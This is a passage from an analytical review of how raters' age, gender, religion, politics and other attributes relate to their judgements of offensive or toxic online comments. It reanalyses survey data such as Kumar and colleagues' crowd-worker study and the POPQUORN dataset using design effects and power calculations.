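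Ethnic differences depend only partly on whom the word insults. Pacific peoples were the least accepting group overall, and they objected to "curry muncher", a slur against South Asians, more often than Asian respondents did (91% against 76%). The Asian category covers people from many countries, including many whom this slur does not target. "Coconut", often used as a slur against Pacific people, was unacceptable to 75% of Pacific respondents, 75% of Māori and 49% of Asian respondents.

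Repeated surveys also show that judgements can change within a few years. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of New Zealanders who called a word totally unacceptable in every broadcasting context rose significantly for 15 of the 26 words included in both surveys, from 57% to 66% in the case of "cunt". Four years is too short for a new generation to replace an old one, so many people have probably changed their minds. Correcting a classifier for differences between age groups would not help much with a change that affects everyone.

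Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, has found a similar distinction between swearing and slurs. For its *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults and held 24 focus groups. Participants generally thought swearing was more acceptable than discriminatory language because swearing does not single out a group. They also thought society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discrimination. In New Zealand, however, people have recently become stricter about some swear words as well.

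### Judging a message offensive and wanting it removed

"Unacceptable in broadcasting" combines two judgements, since a listener may find a word offensive and still accept it in a late-night drama. New Zealanders' answers depended on the setting, especially for "fuck", which 44% found unacceptable in stand-up comedy after 8.30 pm and 74% found unacceptable from a breakfast radio host. That 30-point difference is larger than the gap between Christians and people with no religion. For the N-word, the same change of setting raised the figure only from 78% to 89%.

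Participants in British focus groups for Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021) found it hard to recall being personally offended by a programme. They often judged acceptability by what might offend other people or what children might hear. Most wanted broadcasters to keep using offensive language where the context justified it. A small number said they would be more comfortable without discriminatory language, often because they had heard such words directed at their own community.

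Munzert and colleagues found no major differences between Germans and Americans in how hateful they thought the posts were, but the two groups disagreed about what should be done about them. Americans wanted no action from the platform for 47% of the posts, compared with 37% for Germans. The gap was wider for punishment outside the platform, where Americans chose a fine for 9% of the posts and Germans for 21%. German law already allows fines for insults and incitement, while American law protects most such speech. A model trained on hatefulness ratings might work similarly in both countries, but a model trained on decisions to punish would need the country as an input.

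People who consider a post hateful often don't want it deleted. About 60% of respondents found the statement that women should be punched in the face very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52% wanted the platform to delete it. Respondents also rated later posts as less offensive and hateful than the first one they saw, yet were more inclined to delete them, apparently because they had spent a few minutes moderating.

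Women and left-leaning respondents found the posts more hateful than men and right-leaning respondents did, and were more likely to want action. People who had been targets of hate speech were no more likely to want sanctions. Among the game players, Wells and colleagues found that women considered hate speech more dangerous than men did but did not report it significantly more often. Women were more likely to leave the chat or the match, and men were more likely to laugh. A platform that relied on user reports to learn what offends people would miss much of this gender difference.

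Kumar and colleagues asked people only what they look for under each word, but Munzert and colleagues had the same people rate the same posts for both offensiveness and hatefulness. The two ratings were closely correlated, at .89 in the American sample and .79 in the German one. Respondents answered both questions about each post together, which may have encouraged matching answers. All the posts also attacked groups, and the two ratings would probably differ more for swearing that insults nobody.

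### General opinions and particular messages

Gender gaps look wider when pollsters ask about offensive content in general. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey reported by Refinery29 (2017), 64% of men and 49% of women said that people take offensive content online too seriously. When asked to choose, 56% of men and 36% of women said it was more important that people can speak freely online than that others feel safe. Gender accounts for about 2% and 4% of the variance in these answers, respectively, which is several times the rough estimate for gender in the hate speech experiment.

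Part of the difference may arise because people asked about "offensive content" have to imagine it for themselves, and one person may picture a death threat while another pictures a crude joke. The answers also reflect opinions about other people's sensitivity, and someone who thinks the public overreacts may still find a particular post vile. Pew Research Center's *Some Americans who have been targeted by troubling behaviors online wouldn't call it 'harassment'* (2021) reports that people who had experienced troubling behaviour online but did not consider it harassment were more likely to say that many people take offensive content too seriously.

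Gender and politics overlap as predictors of these opinions, but neither can replace the other. Pew Research Center (2017) found that women in both parties were more likely than men in the same party to think that offensive content is not taken seriously enough. But Republican men stood apart on whether online harassment is a major problem. About 45% of them said it was, compared with around 60% or more of Republican women and of Democrats of both sexes. In 2020, women in both parties were still more concerned than men, although the parties had moved further apart, according to Pew Research Center's *Partisans in the U.S. increasingly divided* (2020).

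A group's general attitude to offensive content can be a poor guide to how it rates specific words, and young men are the clearest example. In Pew's 2017 survey, 73% of men aged 18 to 29 said that people take offensive content online too seriously, a higher share than among men overall. In New Zealand in 2025, men of that age were the least tolerant age group among men when asked about specific words in broadcasts. Differences in country, year and medium may explain some of the contrast.

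A sample that meets demographic quotas can still be unrepresentative in other ways. Participants in the German and American experiment came from a YouGov panel whose members had agreed to let software track their internet use. YouGov matched them to the population on age, gender and education, but a 70-year-old who accepts tracking software may differ from others of the same age. Weighting can correct the share of 70-year-olds in a sample, but not a difference of this kind. Munzert and colleagues analysed their experiment without survey weights, so their estimates describe these respondents more directly than the two countries' populations.

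Surveys also cover very little of what people read online. The New Zealanders judged 31 isolated words, and the German and American respondents judged posts that researchers had written on four topics. Kumar and colleagues' survey of 17,280 people used real comments instead.

Small changes in the task can affect ratings as much as who answers. Before showing respondents the posts, Munzert and colleagues gave some of them a few sentences about government plans to tackle hate speech, and others a few sentences about campaigns against censorship. They expected the first introduction to raise hatefulness ratings and the second to lower them, but both lowered the ratings by about two or three points out of 100, roughly the gap between women's and men's ratings.

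## Large rating datasets: who calls more comments toxic

Two U.S. datasets of ratings of real online comments are central to the debate about rater attributes. Kumar and colleagues had a very large group of crowd workers rate comments for toxicity. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had a much smaller but demographically balanced group rate comments for offensiveness. Both studies found that men and women hardly differ in their ratings, but they reached opposite conclusions about age.

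### A survey of 17,280 crowd workers

Kumar and colleagues collected 549,058 comments in 2019 and 2020 and chose 107,620 of them using toxicity scores from the Perspective API. A random sample would have contained mostly harmless comments, so they took a fixed share from each score band. Half of the final comments scored between 0.5 and 0.8, where raters in a trial had agreed least. Two-thirds came from Twitter and the rest from Reddit and 4chan.

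Raters earned a dollar for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. Just over half were under 35, and only 3% were 65 or older. Some people probably took the survey more than once, because 17,280 people rating twenty comments each would produce only 345,600 ratings, while five ratings for each comment come to 538,100.

For each person, Kumar and colleagues counted how many ratings were "Moderately toxic" or higher. They modelled this count with a regression of the form:

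log(π / (1 − π)) = b₀ + b(age) + b(gender) + b(education) + …

Here π is the probability that a person with a given profile calls a randomly drawn comment toxic. The constant b₀ is the log-odds for a reference profile, and each further term raises or lowers the log-odds for one attribute. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio. For example, the coefficient for ages 25 to 34 is 0.204, and *e*^0.204 is about 1.23, so these raters' odds of calling a comment toxic are about 1.23 times those of raters aged 35 to 44 who match them on the model's other variables.

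Some people call almost everything toxic and others almost nothing, so the number of comments each rater calls toxic varies more than it would if everyone with the same profile were equally likely to do so. The model, a quasi-binomial regression, estimates this extra variation and widens the standard errors to match. Maurer and colleagues note that it has no separate intercept for each rater.

The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into a percentage, assuming that 30% of the reference group's verdicts are "toxic".

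| Raters | Reference group | Odds ratio | "Toxic" verdicts, if 30% in the reference group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 0.952 | 29% |
| Nonbinary people | Men | 0.707 | 23% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.238 | 35% |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.227 | 34% |
| Aged 45–54, 55–64, 65+ | Aged 35–44 | 0.972, 0.980, 0.977 | 29–30% |
| College degree | High school | 1.139 | 33% |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.365 | 37% |
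| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.126 | 33% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 41% |
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.840 | 44% |
| Parents | Not parents | 1.330 | 36% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 1.024 | 31% |
| Have been a target of toxic content | Have not | 1.483 | 39% |
| Have witnessed toxic content | Have not | 0.780 | 25% |

Kumar and colleagues' text and tables disagree in two places. The text reports no relationship for people with a college degree but no advanced degree, while the tables give an odds ratio of 1.139 (*p* < 0.001). The text also reports no significant gender differences, but the appendix gives *p*-values of 0.001 for women and 0.003 for nonbinary people, both below the paper's threshold of 0.01. The difference for women is small, since an odds ratio of 0.952 amounts to about one percentage point.

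The low ratio for nonbinary people (0.707) compares them with men who gave the same answer on LGBTQ+ identity. Many nonbinary people are presumably also in the LGBTQ+ group, and for them the model gives odds about 1.16 times those of a man who is not LGBTQ+ (0.707 × 1.644).

The model contains no interactions, so its odds ratios multiply. A very religious parent with an advanced degree has predicted odds of calling a comment toxic 3.3 times those of a non-religious, childless person who left education after high school. If the second person called 30% of comments toxic, the first would call 59% toxic. Several modest effects can therefore produce a large predicted difference, although Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the effects actually multiply.

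The two ratios for experience are harder to interpret, because raters judged the comments before reporting whether they had seen, or been the target of, comments "similar to the ones" in the survey. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have witnessed a lot of toxic content become desensitised. But someone who thinks the comments are ordinary banter would probably remember seeing many like them, so raters' judgements may have influenced their answers about experience.

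### Seeing more toxicity or ticking more boxes

Kumar and colleagues ran the same regression for each reason that raters ticked when they found a comment toxic. The groups that called more comments toxic also ticked nearly every reason more often.

| Reason ticked | LGBTQ+ | Religion very important | Advanced degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 1.270 | 1.305 | 1.202 |
| Insult | 1.387 | 1.452 | 1.164 |
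| Profanity | 1.323 | 1.604 | 1.187 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.625 | 1.674 | 1.320 |
| Threat | 1.865 | 1.878 | 1.662 |

The ratio for LGBTQ+ raters is lower for identity attacks than for any other reason. Kumar and colleagues think that LGBTQ+ raters may recognise attacks that others miss because they are harassed more often, which would predict an especially high ratio for identity attacks. All three groups have their highest ratios for threats and sexual harassment, the two reasons raters ticked least often overall.

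Careless or generous ticking would produce this pattern, because a few stray ticks raise the odds of a rare label proportionally more than those of a common one. Some respondents may have ticked freely throughout, including on the questions about themselves, though Kumar and colleagues screened for inattention by asking people at the end which word the survey had used and by checking a written answer. The pattern could also be genuine if these groups are quicker to see danger in an ambiguous remark. Either way, the large ratios for religion, sexuality and education may partly reflect a general readiness to apply labels, like the one McGrath and Haslam measured with questions about chess and yeast.

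### POPQUORN, a smaller and more balanced sample

Pei and Jurgens built the POPQUORN dataset, which covers four language tasks, including rating offensiveness. They recruited 262 raters for this task through Prolific, an online research marketplace, which matched the sample to the US population by sex, age and race. Each rater judged 50 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 ("Not offensive at all") to 5 ("Very offensive"). This produced 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments, an average of 8.7 per comment.

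The comments came from Ruddit, a collection with an offensiveness score for each comment. Pei and Jurgens expected demographic attributes to matter most in borderline cases, so they drew most of their sample from the middle of the score range. Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

They then predicted each rating from the rater's gender, race, age and education, allowing each comment its own average rating. Each coefficient shows how many points higher or lower a group rated the same comment than the reference group did.

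| Raters | Reference group | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.022 | 0.020 |
| Nonbinary people | Men | −0.235 | 0.060 |
| Black | Asian | +0.184 | 0.045 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.405 | 0.078 |
| White | Asian | −0.104 | 0.038 |
| Aged 25–29 | Aged 18–25 | −0.185 | 0.043 |
| Aged 30–34 | Aged 18–25 | −0.165 | 0.041 |
| Aged 35–39 | Aged 18–25 | −0.142 | 0.040 |
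| Aged 40–44 | Aged 18–25 | −0.037 | 0.043 |
| Aged 45–49 | Aged 18–25 | −0.087 | 0.044 |
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | −0.141 | 0.046 |
| Aged 55–59 (printed as 54–59) | Aged 18–25 | +0.001 | 0.039 |
| Aged 60–64 | Aged 18–25 | +0.309 | 0.050 |
| Over 65 | Aged 18–25 | +0.117 | 0.042 |
| College degree | High school | −0.015 | 0.023 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.052 | 0.029 |

Pei and Jurgens concluded that ratings differ by race and age, but not by education or between men and women. Black raters gave the highest ratings of any racial group, about 0.29 points above White raters.

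The standard errors are probably too small. The model gives each comment its own average but not each rater, so it treats 50 ratings by one strict person as if 50 people had given them. With ten age bands, a typical band contains only about 25 people. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of half a point, the average of 25 people will typically be off by 0.1 by chance, about twice the reported standard errors. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the data with a rater intercept, no rater attribute on its own had a clear effect.

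Pei and Jurgens also found that White raters' average scores correlated at .66 with the original Ruddit scores, while the correlations for Black and Asian raters were only about .4. They infer that the people who produced the Ruddit scores were mostly White.

But averages over fewer people are noisier, and noise lowers a correlation. In a sample that mirrors the US population, a typical comment would get about six ratings from White people and perhaps one from a Black or Asian person. Given how much POPQUORN's raters agree with each other, a correlation of .66 for an average of six ratings would fall to about .42 for a single rating, even if the groups had identical views. The gap in correlations is therefore not evidence of a racial difference. The regression coefficients do not have this problem, but they depend on a small number of people.

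### Comments in context

Neither survey showed raters the conversation around a comment. Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, tested whether this context affects ratings. They took 1,500 comments that Reddit moderators had removed, each a direct reply to a post with a title and an image. Some Mechanical Turk workers saw only the comment, and others also saw the title and image. All of them answered yes or no when asked whether the comment was toxic. The instructions defined "toxic" broadly as hurtful, derogatory or obscene.

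Madhyastha and colleagues split the comments into three batches of 500, one each for gender, age and politics. Three raters from every group judged each comment in each condition. The table shows the share of comments that at least two of the three called toxic. The batches contain different comments, so only groups within the same batch are comparable.

| Batch | Raters | Comment only | With title and image |
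|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| | Men | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Age | Under 30 | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| | 30 and over | 29.6% | 34.2% |
| Politics | Left | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| | Centre | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| | Right | 10.2% | 4.8% |

Context raised the share of toxic labels in every group except the right-leaning one, where the share fell by half. Across all 1,500 comments, it rose from 28% to 31%. Madhyastha and colleagues call this change significant, but their reported *p*-value is above 0.05. They also write that context affected women but not men, although the increases were similar, at five percentage points for women and four for men.

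They report significant differences between all three political groups, a significant gender difference only when raters saw the context, and no significant age difference. The age result is puzzling because, without context, the older group labelled 148 comments toxic and the younger group 111. A simple paired test would find that gap significant regardless of how many of those comments both groups labelled toxic. The published test must have also used other information, probably the raters' confidence, which differed much more than the labels did. Among raters who saw only the comment, the older group was fully confident in 63% of its answers and the younger group in 40%.

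These tests are also weak evidence about people outside the study. Madhyastha and colleagues let each worker judge up to 50 comments, so 30 people could have filled one group in one condition. A few unusually lenient people could have lowered the right-leaning group's share considerably. To take part, raters had to match the researchers' answers on at least seven of eight test comments. This excludes careless workers but also people who honestly disagree, so the real differences between groups could be wider.

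Even so, the political gap is far wider than the gaps for gender and age, and it conflicts with the odds ratio of 1.024 for conservatives in Kumar and colleagues' survey. The material may be part of the explanation, since the removed comments date from around the 2020 US election. The workers were also spread across the world, and left and right mean different things in different countries.

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely language models match human ratings in five datasets on offensive language. The raters' race made some difference, but here too the effect varied by dataset. The sensitivity of individual raters and the difficulty of the text accounted for more of the variation.

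### The two main datasets side by side

Kumar and colleagues report odds ratios, while Pei and Jurgens report POPQUORN's coefficients in points on a rating scale. A standard formula converts an odds ratio into an approximate Cohen's *d*. POPQUORN's coefficients are on roughly the same scale as *d* if its ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of about one point.

The table compares every age group with people aged 35 to 44, as Kumar and colleagues do. It combines POPQUORN's five-year age bands by taking their simple average.

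| Comparison | Kumar and colleagues: odds ratio | Approximate *d* | POPQUORN: points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women vs. men | 0.952 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| College degree vs. high school | 1.139 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| Advanced degree vs. high school | 1.365 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| Youngest adults (to 24 or 25) vs. 35–44 | 1.238 | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| 25–34 vs. 35–44 | 1.227 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| 45–54 vs. 35–44 | 0.972 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
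| 55–64 vs. 35–44 | 0.980 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| 65 and over vs. 35–44 | 0.977 | −0.01 | +0.21 |

The difference between men's and women's ratings is almost zero in both datasets, and women's ratings are, if anything, slightly lower. The gap was larger in the sexual harassment studies, at about 0.3, probably because most comments on Twitter and Reddit have nothing to do with sex or gender. Even in Munzert and colleagues' experiment on attacks against groups, though, the gap was small.

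In Kumar and colleagues' data, men were more likely than women to tick "sexual harassment" (odds ratio 1.112) and "profanity" (1.115) as reasons for finding a comment toxic. This complicates the idea that women are more alert to sexual content. However, the figures cover only comments that the rater considered at least slightly toxic, so they do not show that men object to more sexual comments overall.

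*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) also found little difference between men and women, but none of its four tasks involved toxicity. Raters judged the emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, whether a text was positive or negative, and how certain a writer was of a statement. The researchers used a permutation test, shuffling the gender labels among the raters up to 10,000 times and checking how often chance produced a gap larger than the real one. This test keeps each person's ratings together, so dozens of ratings from one unusual rater are not counted as independent observations.

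The only significant difference was that men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women when judging sentiment. The test of headlines was very weak because it had only three men and three women, and six people can be split into two groups of three in only twenty ways. Biester and colleagues warn against extending their result to hate speech or toxicity, which often concern the rater's identity. Still, their study suggests that men and women use rating scales in much the same way. If so, a gender gap in toxicity ratings would need an explanation related to the content.

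Raters with advanced degrees were stricter in both datasets, but the difference in POPQUORN was about a third as large as in Kumar and colleagues' data and was not significant. The earlier surveys and psychology studies found almost no effect of education. Kumar and colleagues' ratio of 1.365 is the exception, and careless ticking could have inflated it. POPQUORN has too few raters to rule out a modest effect of advanced degrees.

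### Why the datasets disagree about age

Kumar and colleagues concluded that young adults call more comments toxic, while Pei and Jurgens concluded that people over 60 find comments more offensive. These conclusions conflict partly because the two papers used different reference groups. In both datasets, the youngest adults gave higher ratings than people aged 35 to 44, who gave about the same ratings as people aged 45 to 54. The results differ for people aged 25 to 34 and people over 55.

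Chance could plausibly explain POPQUORN's results, but much less plausibly those of Kumar and colleagues. About 1,200 of their raters were aged 55 to 64, and the 95% confidence interval for that group's odds ratio runs from 0.92 to 1.04. In POPQUORN, people aged 55 to 59 rated the same as the youngest group, those aged 60 to 64 rated 0.31 points higher, and those over 65 only 0.12 points higher. A real effect of age is unlikely to rise so sharply at 60 and then fall again, but a few strict raters in a band of about 25 people could easily cause such a jump.

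The pool of raters may also matter. Kumar and colleagues argue that their regression remains valid even if some groups are over- or under-represented. That holds for the number of older raters, but the results could still mislead if those raters are unlike other people their age. A 65-year-old who does small tasks on Mechanical Turk, for example, may be unusually used to the internet's tone. The same problem could affect Prolific, whose older members are also volunteers, because a demographic quota fixes only how many of them take part. In the New Zealand broadcasting survey, which used population quotas, the youngest and oldest adults were slightly less accepting of bad language than those in between. This resembles POPQUORN's pattern, although the New Zealanders judged single words.

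Both teams deliberately chose borderline comments, so that choice alone cannot explain their opposite results. Their sources differed more, as Reddit supplied all of POPQUORN's comments but only 15% of Kumar and colleagues'. The age gap could also depend on how many slurs a sample contains, because Maurer and colleagues found that older raters in POPQUORN reacted more strongly to hateful words.

The question was different too. In Kumar and colleagues' trial, people mentioned profanity about equally often for "offensive" and "toxic", so "offensive" doesn't seem to bring swearing to mind more readily. Nor did older people seem to object more to swearing. In the main survey, younger raters ticked profanity as a reason more often, with odds ratios of 1.191 for ages 18 to 24 and 0.909 for people over 65, compared with ages 35 to 44.

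Madhyastha and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers about toxicity, as Kumar and colleagues did, but found that older raters labelled more comments toxic than younger ones. If the question's wording or the marketplace determined which age group was stricter, the younger raters should have been stricter here too. The comparison is loose, because Madhyastha and colleagues divided raters at age 30 and recruited workers from many countries.

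Both teams also use familiarity to explain their results, but in opposite ways. Kumar and colleagues suggest that young people know the slang and style of attack on these sites and so recognise more toxicity. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people are less used to Reddit's style and so find it more offensive. Because familiarity could explain either result, neither explanation is supported unless researchers measure familiarity directly. Kumar and colleagues also point out that young people experience more harassment. But their regression already compares people who gave the same answer about being a target, so that difference cannot easily explain the remaining age gap.

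The two regressions also control for different attributes. Kumar and colleagues control for parenthood and the importance of religion, which both strongly predict "toxic" ratings. POPQUORN records neither, according to the list of rater attributes in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such datasets. Its comparison of over-60s with younger people therefore doesn't adjust for either, and older people are more likely to have children.

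These controls could affect the age gap a good deal. If 75% of Kumar and colleagues' raters aged 55 to 64 were parents, compared with 35% of those aged 25 to 34, removing the control for parenthood would shrink the gap between the two groups by about half. Removing the control for LGBTQ+ identity would probably widen it again, because more young people identify as LGBTQ+. The net effect is uncertain, but other researchers could calculate it from Kumar and colleagues' published ratings.

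## What remains once each rater's own tendency is counted

Pei and Jurgens reported differences by race and age in POPQUORN, but their regression had no intercept for each rater. When Maurer and colleagues added one, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The estimated gaps hardly changed, however, and a study of 262 people could easily miss most gaps of that size.

### Fifty ratings by one person

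Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people over 60 give higher toxicity ratings than younger people, and recruits one 62-year-old who happens to be strict. Fifty ratings would show quite precisely how strict this person is, but they would be weak evidence about other people over 60, because the same strictness affects every rating. The researcher needs to recruit more people, since another 50 ratings from the same person would hardly help.

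Medical researchers face the same problem when they study several patients from each practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the two extremes. If patients from one practice are no more alike than patients from different practices, every patient counts in full. If all patients within a practice are identical, only the number of practices matters. A formula called the design effect covers everything in between:

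design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For raters, *m* is the number of ratings per person, and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people. An analyst who ignores these differences underestimates the variance of a group's average by this factor, and its standard error by the square root of the factor. Even a small ρ matters when each person gives many ratings. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which ρ is 0.01. The correct standard error is 4% larger than the uncorrected one with 10 observations per cluster, and more than three times as large with 1,000.

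### The POPQUORN regression with a rater intercept

Maurer and colleagues ran the POPQUORN regression twice. The first run had an intercept for each comment, as Pei and Jurgens had done, and the second added an intercept for each rater. The table shows half of the 16 comparisons. Coefficients are in points on the five-point scale, and each interval is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

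| Comparison | Without rater intercept (*p*) | With rater intercept (*p*) | 95% interval with rater intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women vs. men | −0.02 (0.30) | −0.01 (0.84) | −0.16 to 0.13 |
| Nonbinary people vs. men | −0.23 (<0.001) | −0.23 (0.29) | −0.65 to 0.19 |
| Black vs. Asian | 0.18 (<0.001) | 0.19 (0.24) | −0.13 to 0.50 |
| Hispanic or Latino vs. Asian | −0.41 (<0.001) | −0.40 (0.16) | −0.94 to 0.15 |
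| White vs. Asian | −0.11 (0.005) | −0.10 (0.46) | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| Aged 25–29 vs. over 65 | −0.30 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.06) | −0.61 to 0.02 |
| Aged 60–64 vs. over 65 | 0.20 (<0.001) | 0.19 (0.29) | −0.16 to 0.54 |
| Graduate vs. college degree | 0.07 (0.01) | 0.07 (0.48) | −0.12 to 0.25 |

Without the rater intercept, 14 of the 16 comparisons are significant at the 5% level. With it, none is.

Adding an intercept for each rater barely moved the demographic coefficients but made every standard error about 3.6 times larger. A person's strictness may partly result from their age or background, but if the intercepts had absorbed the demographic effects, the coefficients would have shrunk towards zero. The model estimates the group differences and the intercepts together, and treats each intercept as a random departure from the average of the rater's group.

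The standard errors also show how much raters differ in general strictness. For the comparison of women with men, the standard error rose from 0.020 to 0.072, so the variance rose by a factor of about 12.7. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* solves the design effect formula for the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, and the same method works here. With 50 ratings per person, 12.7 = 1 + 49ρ, so ρ is about 0.24. This is high compared with other fields, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values found in practice between 0 and 0.20.

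A ρ of 0.24 means that about a quarter of the disagreement over the same comment that remains after the regression accounts for demographic attributes comes from some people consistently giving higher ratings than others. For estimating a group's average, one person's 50 ratings are therefore worth about as much as single ratings from four different people (50 / 12.7).

### The choice of reference group

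The reanalysis and the original use different reference groups for age and education. Pei and Jurgens compared each age group with the youngest raters and each education level with high school graduates, while Maurer and colleagues used people over 65 and college graduates. The age and education coefficients therefore cannot be compared directly between the two papers. For example, raters aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group in the original and 0.20 points higher than the oldest group in the reanalysis. The gender and race coefficients are directly comparable because both papers use men and Asian raters as the reference groups.

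Using Asian raters as the reference group also affects which differences can reach significance. They are a small group in a sample that mirrors the US population, so any comparison with them is imprecise. The table doesn't compare Black and White raters directly, but its coefficients imply a gap of 0.29 points between them. If about 180 of the raters were White, the standard error of this gap would be roughly 0.105, based on the standard errors in the table, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.006. The gap would barely stay significant after a correction for the six possible comparisons between four racial groups. This rough calculation suggests that the evidence for a racial difference in POPQUORN is weaker than Pei and Jurgens reported but stronger than it appears in the reanalysis.

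The evidence on age is weaker. The widest gap is 0.49 points, between raters aged 60 to 64 and those aged 25 to 29. By a similar calculation, this gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which would count as significant in a single comparison. But ten age bands allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and the largest of 45 gaps must exceed about 3.2 standard errors before chance is an unlikely explanation.

### How many raters a study needs

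A non-significant result can mean that the groups hardly differ, or that the study was too small to detect a difference. The confidence intervals help to distinguish the two. The interval for the difference between women and men runs from −0.16 to 0.13 points. This excludes anything close to the gap in the harassment studies, where women's ratings were 0.30 standard deviations higher, which would be about a third of a point in POPQUORN. The interval for the difference between Black and Asian raters runs from −0.13 to 0.50, which is compatible with both no difference and a gap of half a point.

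Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8, or 0.071 for a gap of 0.2 points. The next table shows POPQUORN's power to detect a gap of that size, and how many raters a study with the same demographic mix and 50 ratings per person would need to reach 80%. It assumes the regression used 246 of the 262 raters, since Pei and Jurgens dropped the 16 who belonged to very small categories.

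| Comparison | Standard error | Power to detect a gap of 0.2 | Raters needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women vs. men | 0.072 | 79% | 250 |
| White vs. Asian | 0.135 | 32% | 870 |
| Black vs. Asian | 0.160 | 24% | 1,200 |
| Aged 25–29 vs. over 65 | 0.159 | 24% | 1,200 |
| Hispanic or Latino vs. Asian | 0.279 | 11% | 3,700 |

POPQUORN is therefore about large enough to study gender but far too small to study race or ten age bands. Oversampling small groups or using fewer, wider age bands could help.

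Collecting more ratings from the same people would achieve very little. The standard errors imply that raters' personal tendencies have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, and that the remaining noise in a single rating has one of about 0.98. The variance of one person's average is then

0.55² + 0.98² / 50 = 0.30 + 0.02

Having each person rate 100 comments instead of 50 would shrink only the second term and reduce the standard errors by 1.5%, while doubling the number of raters would reduce them by 29%. With the same total number of ratings, a study could halve the standard errors by asking 1,230 people to rate 10 comments each instead of asking 246 people to rate 50, although recruiting more people also costs money.

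### Why the larger survey is less affected

Kumar and colleagues did not use a rater intercept either, but their survey doesn't have the same problem. Their regression treated each person's twenty ratings as a single result, such as seven toxic out of twenty, and the quasi-binomial model widened the standard errors to allow for strict and lenient raters. This is roughly equivalent to multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, with *m* = 20.

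If 30% of verdicts are "toxic", 345,600 independent verdicts would give a standard error of about 0.007 for the comparison of women with men. Kumar and colleagues report 0.015, about twice as much, because their model corrects for each rater's own tendency. The correction may be slightly too small if some people took the survey several times and the model counted them as different raters.

Most of the results would remain significant even if a harsher correction made the standard errors another 3.6 times larger. The effects of religion, LGBTQ+ identity, parenthood, an advanced degree and being aged 25 to 34 would still pass the paper's threshold of *p* < 0.01, but the differences for women, college graduates, racial minorities and people aged 18 to 24 would not. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the main findings, although careless answers or an unusual pool of workers could still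 distort them.

Maurer and colleagues also fitted models with rater intercepts to Kumar and colleagues' data, using three random subsets that made up about 16% of the ratings. No demographic attribute stood out in all three. This is weak evidence against the original findings, because the models also included each rater's view on whether the comment should stay online. That answer is so close to a toxicity rating that it leaves little for age or religion to explain.

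Maurer and colleagues' other models gave similar results. In a hate speech dataset with 1,385 raters, no rater attribute stood out on its own. They also split the 4,309 raters of D3CODE, a dataset of online comments rated by people from 21 countries, into two random halves and analysed each separately. The only attribute that stood out on its own in both halves was the moral importance a person places on protecting others from harm. However, all these models use a statistical prior that pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero. This prior helps pick out the strongest of several hundred candidates, but it will often miss a real difference of a tenth of a point.

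### How much of the disagreement attributes explain

Unlike statistical significance, the share of disagreement that an attribute explains doesn't grow with the number of raters, so it is a better guide to how much the attribute matters.

Kumar and colleagues' odds ratios can be converted into rough shares of variance. A logistic regression like theirs assumes an underlying scale of perceived toxicity on which unexplained differences have a variance of about 3.3. On that scale, the importance of religion explains about 2% of the variance, LGBTQ+ identity about 1%, age about 0.4% and gender less than 0.1%. Religion's share is small even though the coefficient for people who consider religion very important is 30 times its standard error.

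Wang and colleagues directly measured how much of the disagreement over the same text was linked to attributes such as age, with ratings reduced to offensive or not offensive. They had to correct for chance because, in POPQUORN, fewer than nine raters judged each comment, so most of the ten age bands had one rater or none. With one rater in each band, an uncorrected calculation would attribute all of the disagreement to age.

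| Dataset | Raters per text | Most that any single attribute explains |
|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 32.6 | 6.2% |
| POPQUORN | 8.7 | 2.6% |
| DICES (conversations with AI systems) | 81.0 | 1.7% |

The attributes in POPQUORN and DICES were gender, race, age and education. For D3CODE, Wang and colleagues also tested country and world region, so its higher figure may reflect nationality rather than age or gender.

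In POPQUORN, raters' personal tendencies account for a quarter of the disagreement, about nine times the largest share for any demographic attribute. The comparison is approximate because the estimate for personal tendencies uses the full five-point scale.

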